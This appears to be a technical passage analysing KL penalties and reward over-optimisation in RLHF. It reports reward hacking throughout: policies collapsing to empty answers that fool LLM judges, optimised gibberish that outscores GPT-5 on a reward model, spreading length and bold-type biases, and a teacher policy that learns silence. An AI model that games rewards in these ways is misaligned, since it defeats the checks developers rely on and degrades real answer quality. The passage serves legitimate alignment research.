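Judges also differ in the kind of string that fools them, which affects how much KL divergence a policy needs to exploit them. Li, Wu and Liu removed from one pool every string that contained conversation markup, a role name, a verdict word or a reference to the answer. Omni-Judge's false-positive rate fell from 30% to 1%, so its weakness lay almost entirely in text that a policy would rarely write. Qwen3-30B's rate fell only from 98% to 95%. The string "Okay," fooled this judge on 85% of MATH questions and 87% of GSM8K questions, and chat models often begin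 responses with that word.

### From perplexity to nats

Li, Wu and Liu describe how natural their strings are by *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, per token. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ ln p(token) ),

where p(token) is the probability that the model gives each token after the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that, on (geometric) average, each token had a probability of one in ten. Taking logarithms and multiplying by T gives the text's total improbability in nats:

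−ln p(text) = T · ln(perplexity).

If a policy always gives the same complete response, its KL divergence from the reference policy is the negative log of the probability that the reference policy assigns to that response. For example, a four-token response with a perplexity of 10 under the reference policy has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the KL divergence is 9.2 nats.

| Perplexity | 1 token | 4 tokens | 7 tokens |
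|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 9.2 | 16.1 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 18.4 | 32.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 55.3 | 96.7 |

The strings from the search, like those of Zhao and colleagues, had perplexities between about 1 and 100. Li, Wu and Liu also generated three-token strings using the judge's gradients, which show how to change an input to get a particular verdict. Those strings had perplexities between a million and 100 million, or 41 to 55 nats in total for the three tokens.

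The range from 1 to 100 is too wide to settle whether a KL limit helps. At the lower end, a string adds almost no KL divergence. At the upper end, a seven-token string adds 32 nats, which exceeds a strict limit.

The perplexity measurement also comes from the wrong model for this purpose. Li, Wu and Liu computed it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is one of the judges, but the policy in their main training runs started from the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They placed each string after a question and a heading for the final step of a solution. A policy is given a different prompt, and is unlikely to assign the same words the same probability there. For each question, they report the lowest perplexity of any string in the pool, whether or not that string fools the judge on that question. The strings that earn reward could therefore take more KL divergence to reach than the reported range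 implies.

The perplexity figure also leaves out the probability of stopping after the string, but a bare opener is an exploit only if the response ends there. In the earlier example of the one-word answer "Solution", stopping accounted for 11.5 of the 14.5 nats. An empty response has no opener, so its only unlikely event is the end-of-response token in first position.

When a string follows a full answer, the reference is more likely to end the response after it than if the string stood alone, but the policy has to keep writing where the reference would normally stop. The string's perplexity at the start of a response does not measure how much KL divergence it adds after an answer.

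### Training runs that ended in empty answers

A false-positive rate shows that an exploit exists, but testing whether a policy finds it takes a training run. Li, Wu and Liu trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct by GRPO on 500 MATH problems, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. Each run drew 16 responses per step for 500 steps, 8,000 in all. They used ten random seeds and counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong responses.

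Five of the ten runs on MATH and three of the ten on GSM8K collapsed. No runs collapsed when a retrained version of the judge gave the reward. Of the 13,190 wrong responses that the original judge accepted in the 20 runs, 88% were empty. That percentage depends heavily on a few runs, since a single GSM8K run produced 5,629 of the 13,190.

In one MATH run, the policy wrote coherent solutions for the first 150 steps, then rapidly shortened them, and gave only empty responses from about step 170. By the end, the judge had accepted 216 wrong responses, of which 200 were empty or nearly empty. Most of the others were repeated fragments.

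The runs show that a policy can find such exploits unaided, within a few thousand responses. They are weaker evidence about the KL penalty. The description of the set-up gives the learning rate, batch sizes and size of the trainable adapter, but no KL coefficient, so the collapses can't count as failures of a penalty.

Some of the shortening may not be reward hacking. Two of the ten MATH runs with the retrained judge also ended with responses averaging under 30 words, although that judge accepted very few wrong answers. One GSM8K run with the retrained judge ended with empty responses. A learning rate of 0.0005 on a very small model may be enough to destabilise training, after which a lenient judge rewards the resulting responses.

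Other policies and judges gave different results:

- With a policy of 7 billion parameters and the same judge on MATH, three runs produced 96, 164 and 191 accepted errors, all under the threshold for collapse. The larger policy solved more problems, so it had less to gain from an exploit.
- With General-Verifier, a specialised judge that writes out its reasoning, all five runs collapsed, and about half of the 8,000 responses in each were accepted errors. The policy gave truncated solutions without an answer, and the judge supplied an answer of its own and approved it.
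- With Omni-Judge, the run did not collapse at all. The policy never wrote the conversation markup that fools this judge, and the judge rejected the empty and garbled responses that the policy did write.

The Omni-Judge run is the best evidence that a high false-positive rate under attack need not lead to exploitation. Omni-Judge had the highest false-positive rate of any judge when a string followed a wrong answer, but the small policy still found no exploit.

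Sampling explains part of this. An exploit that turns up in N responses usually has a probability of about 1/N or higher, so a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of at most about ln N nats from the reference policy. That is 11.7 nats for the 120,000 responses in the run of Zhao and colleagues, and 9.0 for the 8,000 responses in each run of Li, Wu and Liu. A KL limit looser than ln N excludes very few of the exploits that a run of that size could find by chance.

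A policy can reach rarer exploits only in stages, as may have happened in the MATH run, where solutions became shorter before they became empty. A three-token string with a perplexity of a million has a probability of 1 in 10^18, and there is no obvious intermediate step towards it. A loose KL limit of 50 nats would permit some of these strings, but no training run would ever sample one.

### How a five-token answer appears in the KL log

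The surge in KL in Zhao and colleagues' run suggests that a developer who monitors the divergence could catch this kind of collapse. How clearly the surge appears in the log depends on whether the log records the total KL for each response or the average per token. Their text does not give values for the surge or specify which measure they plotted.

The table compares a five-token exploit, counting the end-of-response token, with two ordinary 500-token responses. The exploit has a total KL of 15 nats. One ordinary response comes from a policy that has moved a little from the reference, and the other from a policy that has moved further.

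| Response | Total KL | KL per token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 500 tokens, small shift | 10 nats | 0.02 |
| Ordinary, 500 tokens, larger shift | 40 nats | 0.08 |
| Exploit, 5 tokens | 15 nats | 3 |

If the policy collapses from the first state, the total KL rises by half, which is easy to mistake for normal progress, while the per-token KL rises 150-fold. If it collapses from the second state, the total KL falls from 40 to 15, as if the policy had moved back towards the reference, but the per-token KL still rises nearly 40-fold.

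The per-token KL also depends on how the code averages over a batch. Suppose half the responses in a batch are the exploit and half are ordinary responses with the smaller shift. Dividing the batch's total KL by its total number of tokens gives 0.05 nats, because the ordinary responses are long and supply almost all the tokens. Computing the per-token KL of each response and then averaging over responses gives 1.5 nats.

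The difference also matters when training adjusts β to keep the KL near a target. With a target of 0.02 nats per token, the measured value of 3 would be far too high, and β would rise steeply. With a target of 20 nats per response, the measured value of 15 would be too low, and β would fall, which weakens the penalty on the exploit.

Response length is the more reliable warning sign, because a drop from hundreds of tokens to fewer than 30 is visible under any convention. But it only detects exploits that replace the answer. A stock phrase at the start of an otherwise normal response doesn't noticeably change the length or the per-token KL.

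### Exploits that are out of reach

Researchers have also found high-scoring text that a KL limit would exclude, such as the token string of Kwa and colleagues from the section on KL cost, which has a log-probability of −1,339.7. The search covered sequences of 133 tokens. If the string used all 133 positions, its average negative log-probability is about 10 nats per token, a perplexity of roughly 24,000.

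Using the string 1% of the time takes 13.35 nats of KL divergence and barely raises the average reward. The string scored 2.2377, while the chat model's own responses averaged 0.3329, so the average rises by 0.01 · (2.2377 − 0.3329), or 0.019. The paper reports 0.02571, which does not follow from those inputs, but either gain is tiny for that much divergence.

The reward gain exceeds the KL penalty only if β is below about 0.0014, whether the policy uses the string rarely or always. If scores were normally distributed, the best policy within 13.35 nats of the reference would raise the average reward by about 5.2 standard deviations. The search ran for only 1,000 iterations, so a longer one might find strings that score higher or add less KL divergence.

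Gibberish can score far higher against other reward models. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. Their method, TOMPA, trains a language model by reinforcement learning but uses a fixed rule to replace each token it writes with a different one before the reward model scores the text. The reward model receives repetitive fragments in a mixture of languages.

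They used two replacement rules and tested each on 100 prompts with eight responses per prompt. Under one rule, the gibberish outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt in 97.6% of cases. Under the other, it did so in all 800 cases, averaging 43.8 against GPT-5's 17.5. Sequences of random tokens averaged −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5. The reward model therefore gives most gibberish a low score, and it took an optimiser to find gibberish that it scores too highly.

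A policy in ordinary training is very unlikely to reach this text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues switched off the KL penalty and scrambled the vocabulary, which normal training does not do. The scrambling lets the attacking model stay fairly close to its usual output while the reward model receives text that no language model would normally write. Without it, the policy would have to produce the gibberish itself, and every unlikely token would add to the KL penalty.

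The better attack earns 26.3 points more reward than GPT-5's answers. If the reference policy scored as well as GPT-5, that lead would offset the penalty for 263 nats of KL divergence at β = 0.1 and 2,630 nats at β = 0.01. Over a response of 2,048 tokens, the maximum length in the experiment, 2,630 nats is 1.3 nats per token, which corresponds to a perplexity of 3.6.

Random tokens add many times more KL divergence than that, but repeated fragments add little after the first few copies, because a language model then assigns the next copy a high probability. A penalty as weak as the one in the collapsed run of Zhao and colleagues might therefore fail to outweigh the reward for such text. The harder obstacle is again sampling, since an ordinary policy would have to produce a long stretch of the right gibberish by chance before training could reward it. One of the two attacks earned much of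 its reward only when the reward model scored the full-length response, so in that case at least, short samples would give training little to reinforce.

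## Length, formatting and true quality as KL grows

A strict KL limit might exclude a bare "Solution" or an empty answer, because these are usually rare under the reference policy. But many reference policies already produce long answers, bulleted lists and bold type a good share of the time. Raising that share substantially takes between a hundredth of a nat and a few nats, so few KL limits prevent it.

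### Longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023) measured how much of the improvement from PPO comes from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter models at β = 0.04 on three preference datasets: WebGPT (human judgments of answers to open-ended questions), Stack (upvotes on technical answers) and RLCD (synthetic preferences between chat replies).

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
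|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Average tokens after PPO with β tripled | 120 | 250 | 97 |

One study separated the effect of length on reward from other effects by grouping answers into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing the rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from answers moving to longer bands. Stack answers started close to the length limit, so they had less room to grow.

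The preference labels favoured longer answers only slightly. Always picking the longer answer matches 56% of the labels on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. The reward models relied on length much more. Their predictions had low confidence on most training pairs, and their confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favoured the longer answer. But a harmlessness reward model trained by Singhal and colleagues gave slightly lower scores to longer answers, and PPO against it didn't make answers longer.

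Lengthening an answer takes little KL because the policy only has to stop less often. Suppose the reference policy has a 1 in 5 chance of ending its answer after each 20-token sentence, so its answers average 100 tokens. A policy with a 1 in 11.5 chance averages 230 tokens, and its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.55 nats. Real answer lengths vary less than this, and on WebGPT and Stack the lengths before and after training hardly overlapped, so the real shift probably took more KL. Even so, the earlier example of padded answers needed only 4.6 nats.

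### Lists, bold type and flattery

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed a pattern from responses that contained it, then asked judges and reward models to choose between the two versions. An unbiased judge would pick each version about half the time. The table shows how often four of these judges and models preferred the version with the pattern, over 200 pairs for each pattern. An affirmative opening is a phrase such as "Sure, here are".

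| Judge or reward model | Bold | List | Emoji | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Skywork-Critic (8B) | 99% | 89% | 97% | 85% |
| FsfairX (8B) | 96% | 69% | 15% | 60% |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 98% | 51% | 55% | 29% |

All four favoured bold type but disagreed about the other patterns, so policies trained against different ones would pick up different habits. The preference for bold type can outweigh content. In two examples, GPT-4 ranked the weaker of two answers lower, then ranked it higher once it had bold type.

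A small number of biased labels can create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues removed every response with the pattern from a set of 71,600 comparisons and trained a reward model on the rest. This model preferred lists 51% of the time. Adding about 100 pairs in which the list version won (0.14% of the data) raised this to 71.5%, and about 500 pairs raised it to 77.5%. For bold type, adding about 500 pairs raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

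They then optimised against a reward model trained on biased pairs of both kinds. Besides best-of-n and PPO, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses without reinforcement learning. In the iterative version, the current policy writes new responses in each round and the reward model ranks them. The last column below comes from applying the KL cost formula to their frequencies, and the real divergence was probably much higher.

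| Method and pattern | Before | After | Least KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, bold | 42.8% | 51.9% | 0.02 |
| Best-of-n, lists | 57.1% | 64.4% | 0.01 |
| PPO, bold | 0.37% | 22.7% | 0.74 |
| PPO, lists | 27.0% | 46.9% | 0.09 |
| Iterative DPO, bold | 0.37% | 26.9% | 0.93 |
| Iterative DPO, lists | 27.0% | 55.6% | 0.18 |

PPO made bold type about 60 times as common, which requires a KL divergence of less than one nat. The best-of-n runs started from a chat model that already used bold type in 43% of responses, while the other runs started from a model fine-tuned only on example answers. Using bold in every response requires at least 5.6 nats from the fine-tuned model and 0.85 from the chat model. A KL limit therefore gives much less protection against overuse of bold when the reference is an already trained chat model.

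Measures of quality gave mixed results as the formatting spread. After PPO, the policy's score on AlpacaEval, a length-corrected test of instruction-following, rose from 10% to 29%. But GPT-4 judges that test and favours the same patterns. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics, which formatting can't influence, fell from 76.9% to 73.6%, while accuracy on harder mathematics and on programming hardly changed.

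Later work suggests that these biases persist. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text among the features that reward models exploit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds sycophancy, in which a model flatters users or endorses their existing beliefs. The affirmative openings that Zhang and colleagues tested are related to flattery but milder, so their figures don't measure it, but the KL calculation is the same. If the reference policy opens 1 in 20 responses with praise for the question, always doing so requires a KL divergence of 3.0 nats.

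### True reward against KL

The formatting experiments show how easily a habit spreads, but they don't measure overall quality at each level of KL. Gao and colleagues measured this in the founding experiment on over-optimisation. They replaced human judgments with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these comparisons.

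They optimised language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the proxies, using best-of-n or PPO. The PPO runs had no KL penalty except in one experiment, so KL measured how far each run had gone. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and true reward measured from the reference policy's average, these curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n: true reward = d · (α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: true reward = d · (α − β · ln d)

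Here α and β are fitted constants, and β isn't the penalty coefficient. Roughly, α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly the gain turns into a loss. The constants differ between the two methods and change with the proxy.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, reached at about best-of-148. The reinforcement-learning curve, for which the table uses α = 0.6 and β = 0.24, peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). All four constants are invented, but they reproduce the pattern that Gao and colleagues describe.

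| KL (nats) | True reward, best-of-n | True reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 0 | 1.07 |
| 20 | −0.53 | 1.08 |
| 100 | out of reach | 0.47 |

Lowering each curve's β by a fifth moves the reinforcement-learning peak from 20 nats to 70, but the best-of-n peak only from 4 nats to 6.25. A small error in the fitted constants can therefore mislead a developer who uses the reinforcement-learning curve to decide when to stop training.

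Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at zero, so they don't expect it to hold very close to the reference policy. Other forms they tried fitted worse.

Larger proxies had a lower β, so true reward fell more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL.

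The curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts are much less regular. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten draws, the answer that scored highest on a small proxy was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 draws, the top answer was about a tornado, and it scored higher on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. With 30,000 draws, the top answer was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. The tornado answer is fluent and on topic, so its style would not alert a developer to the error.

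### Later experiments with more data and newer models

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and best-of-n used up to 8,192 draws, a KL divergence of about 8 nats. For each M, the paper recorded the highest true reward that any n achieved.

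This peak grew in line with √(ln M), so each further improvement needed many times more data than the last. The formula explained 95 to 99% of the variation, across model sizes and with or without label noise. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about as well as √(ln M), so the slow growth is better established than its exact form.

Their theory explains why data and KL trade off. It treats true rewards as independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ, and assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about responses outside the pair. Under a KL limit of K nats, the gain in true reward can then be at most

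σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), a higher limit no longer raises the maximum gain. With 300,000 comparisons, that point is 13.3 nats if every response is relevant to every prompt and 8.7 nats if 1% are. This agrees with the earlier count of how far labels reach, in which N labelled responses cover about ln N nats.

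The theory shows where gains in true reward stop, but it doesn't show at what KL true reward starts to fall. To prove that policies can achieve gains of this order, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that equals the best possible estimate of true reward given the data. Optimising such a proxy never lowers the average true reward, however high the KL. Real proxies are less accurate, so optimising them can lower true reward.

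Aouad and colleagues also imitated training with a KL penalty by reweighting the 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt according to their proxy scores, and found the same growth with M. But reweighting can't produce a response that isn't in the sample, so it misses any exploit that a trained policy would reach in stages. They leave tests with real policy training and human preferences to future work.

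*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that DPO and related methods show a similar decline at higher KL, even though they don't train a separate reward model. The rise and fall therefore isn't limited to PPO or to methods that train an explicit reward model.

### The penalty as early stopping

In their one experiment with a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size at several penalty strengths. At any given KL, the policy had the same true reward whatever the penalty strength, and the same as without a penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL, so the penalty acted like early stopping.

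At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy reward but left the true reward unchanged, so the gap between them widened. The researchers warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). They set the penalty to zero in all their other PPO runs. PPO also limits how far each update moves from a recent version of the policy, which slows the growth of KL from the reference. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and the researchers don't know why.

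*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also concludes from the higher proxy reward that the penalised runs must have learned a different policy. Two policies with equal KL and equal true reward can still behave differently, so the penalty may have changed which exploits the policy uses even though the true reward matched.

When Singhal and colleagues tripled β, the results were broadly consistent with early stopping, in that the stronger penalty limited how much the policy gained without reliably steering it away from longer answers. On WebGPT the answers were much shorter than after standard PPO, but the reward gain was also smaller, and language models imitating human raters preferred these answers to the standard PPO ones only 45% of the time. On RLCD the answers were slightly longer than with the weaker penalty, and the share of the reward gain that was not due to length fell from 27%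 to 19%.

Other evidence suggests that the penalty can do more than stop training early:

- Lambert writes that a higher KL penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL, although reaching that KL may take more training steps. This directly contradicts the result of Gao and colleagues.
- Ackermann and colleagues lowered β in stages while keeping the original reference, and this gave notably better results than a fixed β. The reference resets described earlier worked better still.
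- *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* compares the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. Well-tuned runs with the penalty moved away from the reference quickly at first and then slowly. With the largest model, which had 6.9 billion parameters, training stayed stable at a small KL.

Singhal and colleagues also found a case where the penalty mattered for quality. They replaced the reward model with a score based only on how close an answer's length was to a target, and trained with and without the penalty. They then measured how often simulated raters preferred the trained policies' answers to the reference policy's.

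| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length score, KL penalty on | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| PPO with the length score, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of 8 answers from the reference | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length score worked about as well as a learned reward model. On RLCD, removing the KL penalty lengthened the average answer from 98 to 163 tokens and eliminated nearly all of the improvement. Singhal and colleagues suggest that repetitive filler diverges more from the reference than informative text does, so the penalty pushes the policy to reach the target length with real content. Their hypothesis fits the arithmetic of KL, since a penalty can exclude repetitive filler while permitting longer, fluent answers.

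The evidence doesn't support a general rule that the penalty leaves true reward unchanged at a given KL. Gao and colleagues tested only one pairing of policy and proxy, and Ackermann and colleagues showed with staged schedules that the path of training affects the outcome. Treating the penalty as early stopping is still a sensible first approximation, because in these experiments a stronger penalty mainly reduced how far the policy moved.

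### Why equal KL can mean different policies

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, PPO needed much more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, and more to over-optimise. Best-of-n changes a response's probability only according to its rank on the proxy, so all of its KL goes into selecting higher scores. Each PPO step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and some of the KL goes into changes that affect neither the proxy nor the true reward.

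PPO and best-of-n look much more alike when plotted against proxy reward instead of KL. At first, PPO needs a larger rise in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same true reward, but its true reward then peaks at a higher level. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimisation between methods, although it gives clean trends within one method. Even two versions of reinforcement learning can reach different proxy rewards at the same KL. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports a variant that achieved higher proxy reward than standard training at almost every KL.

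A developer therefore can't apply a safe KL from best-of-n to PPO. If true reward peaks at 4 nats under best-of-n, PPO may still be improving at 20, but a PPO run at 4 nats isn't necessarily safe. The jump in bold type from 0.37% to 22.7% is an example of the small, well-aimed changes that Gao and colleagues meant. If the other 3.26 of the 4 nats went into harmless changes of wording, the total KL wouldn't reveal the increase in bold type.

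Logged KL values can also be hard to interpret afterwards. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a study of reward models that write out their judgments, plots true reward against logged KL. Some of the logged values were negative, and the researchers could not fully reconstruct how the code had processed the values, so they did not fit a KL scaling law.

### What the fall in true reward reveals about its cause

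Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extrapolation error. On this reading, β measures extrapolation and declines for larger proxies because they are more robust.

Selecting for a reward model's error on a rare response can produce the same kind of curve. The invented reward model from the previous discussion of what a small KL guarantees is exact except on a 1-in-10,000 exploit, which has a proxy reward of 6 and a true reward of −2. Best-of-n with this model gives the following results.

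| n | KL (nats) | True reward | Frequency of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.76 | 0.16% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.46 | 1.0% |
| 500 | 5.2 | 2.79 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.74 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.15 | 63% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | −1.98 | 99.8% |

True reward peaks near 5 nats and then collapses, although the proxy remains equally accurate on honest responses. The drop is steeper than in the fitted curves, but averaging over many prompts with exploits of different rarity would smooth it. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) derives a similar fall for a simple case with a fixed list of responses, each with its own reward estimate. Over-optimisation arises there because a limited number of comparisons leaves errors in the estimates, even though every response is on the list.

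Best-of-n also complicates the idea that the policy has moved away from the proxy's training data, because the reference policy wrote every winning response. The tornado answer, for example, came up within 100 draws. A response that is rare for its prompt may still differ from anything in that data, so the error could come from both extrapolation and selection.

The curves leave out biases that come from the raters. If the gold model gives higher scores to bulleted lists, a policy that writes more lists improves by that standard. If human raters share that bias, the measured curve would keep rising, but the quality that the designers want might not.

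Changing what the policy may do gives better evidence about the cause than the shape of the curve does. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that a policy trained with a KL penalty over-optimised at a smaller KL, while a method that keeps the policy within the region covered by the reward model's data avoided over-optimisation even at a larger KL. This supports the extrapolation account in that experiment, since the fall in true quality disappeared when the policy stayed among familiar responses. It is also evidence against KL as a measure of familiarity, because the penalised policy left the covered region at a smaller KL.

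## When the reference policy already gives exploits some probability

The KL divergence needed to reach an exploit depends on how often the reference policy produces it. Developers train that policy to predict text written by people or by other models. It can give an exploit some probability either because the exploit appears in its training data or because the data don't rule it out. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues study what happens when the people in the data never show the bad behaviour in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024).

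### Close to the model, far from the people

Suppose the designers trust a group of people never to take some bad action, but a model trained to predict these people gives the action a probability of 1%. If a policy trained against a reward matches the model exactly, it also takes the action 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the model is zero. If the model is otherwise accurate, the people's divergence from it is ln(1/0.99), about 0.01 nats. But the policy's divergence from the people is infinite, because the policy sometimes does something they never do.

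Cohen and colleagues prove that this can happen no matter how small the two finite divergences are. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to the model without being close to the people the model imitates. Training a predictor reduces KL(people‖model), which is large if the model gives almost no probability to something people do, but barely rises if the model gives a little probability to something they don't do.

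The policy in the example is no worse than the reference. Harm occurs when training makes the action more common, and a KL limit of 4.6 nats allows it to go from 1% of responses to all of them.

### What an ideal predictor can't rule out

A better predictor might give the bad action a much smaller probability. To find out how small, Cohen and colleagues analyse Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that no computer can run exactly. It takes a weighted average of the predictions of every possible prediction program. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^−n, and programs that predict the data well gain weight. The reference policy is this mixture, ξ, after it has learned from trusted people.

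The theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before, such as the first time that the agent's next action would send an email to the White House. Once E happens, some policy π earns an average reward above any chosen target v below the maximum, while satisfying

KL(π‖ξ) < Δ · ln 2, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) + d.

K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. U is the reward function over the agent's whole history, h is the history so far, and d is a constant for the code that does the planning. Cohen and colleagues state the bound as Δ/log 2, but their proof gives the tighter bound Δ · ln 2 when the divergence is in nats.

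1. Take any program in the mixture and write a modified copy. The copy makes the same predictions until E happens, then searches for a policy that earns more than v and follows it.
2. The copy needs at most Δ extra bits: a description of E, the reward function, the number that tells the search when to stop, and the planning code. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
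3. Until E happens, the original and the copy make identical predictions, so no data can favour one over the other.
4. When E happens, the copies together still hold at least a 2^−Δ share of the total weight. The mixture therefore gives any course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it, which keeps the divergence below Δ · ln 2.

The bound covers everything the agent does after E, however long that lasts, and it doesn't depend on how the people behaved. The agent can also imitate the reference until E happens, which adds no KL divergence and leaves its whole KL limit for the switch.

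If Δ were 30 bits, the switch would take less than 21 nats. Cohen and colleagues call d small, but planning code that fits in 100 bytes would take 800 bits, or 555 nats, which is more than the KL of the PPO runs described earlier. However, the KL of those runs is per response, while the KL in the theorem is summed over the agent's remaining lifetime. A limit of 10 nats on each of 100 responses allows 1,000 nats in total, which would be enough for the switch if the agent could spread it over many responses.

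The theorem assumes an ideal predictor and a reward function with a short description. Concluding that the resulting policy is dangerous also requires assuming that near-maximal reward is bad. Cohen and colleagues defend this assumption for an agent that could take control of its own reward, but it's less plausible for a reward model that scores single chat replies. Like the theorem on heavy tails, this theorem shows that such a policy exists, not that training would find it.

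### Why more data helps so slowly

More data about the trusted people makes the predictor more accurate in familiar situations. The extra data affects the bound only through K(E). With more data, simple events are more likely to have happened already, so events that are still new tend to need longer descriptions.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data. There are always simple new events ahead because reaching time step T is a new event, and some enormous values of T have very short descriptions. For example, 10^100 takes six characters to write, while a typical number of that size takes about a hundred digits.

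The result doesn't limit how far ahead the next simple novelty lies. After a million steps, the next round-number landmark might be nine million steps away, and an agent with a shorter lifetime would never reach it. Other simple novelties may come sooner. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The weakness they identify is in the reference policy, and they don't conclude that developers should replace KL with another measure of distance. A limit on total variation distance would be worse even if the reference imitated the people perfectly. With a limit of 0.1, a policy could take a catastrophic action 10% of the time although the reference never takes it. A KL limit rules out any action the reference never takes.

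### A teacher who says nothing

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy on top of Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. The policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

They first tried PPO with a fixed penalty per nat of KL. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and when they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. They then built a cap into the policy. Before each token, the policy chooses how much of its remaining KL to use, and the code mixes the policy's distribution with Mixtral's until the divergence matches that amount. They ran three experiments with a cap of 20 nats per conversation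 and four with a cap of 10, and discarded one of the four because the agent had learned too little.

With 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then replied with empty messages, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. Empty messages also let more exchanges fit in a conversation. If an ordinary exchange takes 64 tokens and an empty one takes 8, a conversation fits either four ordinary student replies, which score at most 4 points in total, or 32 empty ones, which score 16. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges.

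Most of the KL went into the first few empty turns. After those, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so each further empty turn added almost nothing. With 10 nats, the policy moved towards silence less reliably and kept the double spacing. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the conversation length under the same cap on total KL, silence was about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, although the KL per token had halved. They therefore advise developers to track total KL.

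In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base model's teaching above the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time and above the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time. Cohen and colleagues describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They also acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons other than that it maximises reward, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem's premise that reward-seeking behaviour has a short description.

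They argue that real teachers would stay silent in fewer than 1 in 22,000 such conversations (e^10 is about 22,000), which would put the 10-nat policy more than 10 nats from real people. That rate is a guess. Mixtral learned from general text, where blank turns may be more common than in real lessons. If so, the silence may come from the training data rather than from the predictor's caution about new situations. A policy 10 nats from the predictor can exploit the silence in either case.

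### An imitator that asks for help

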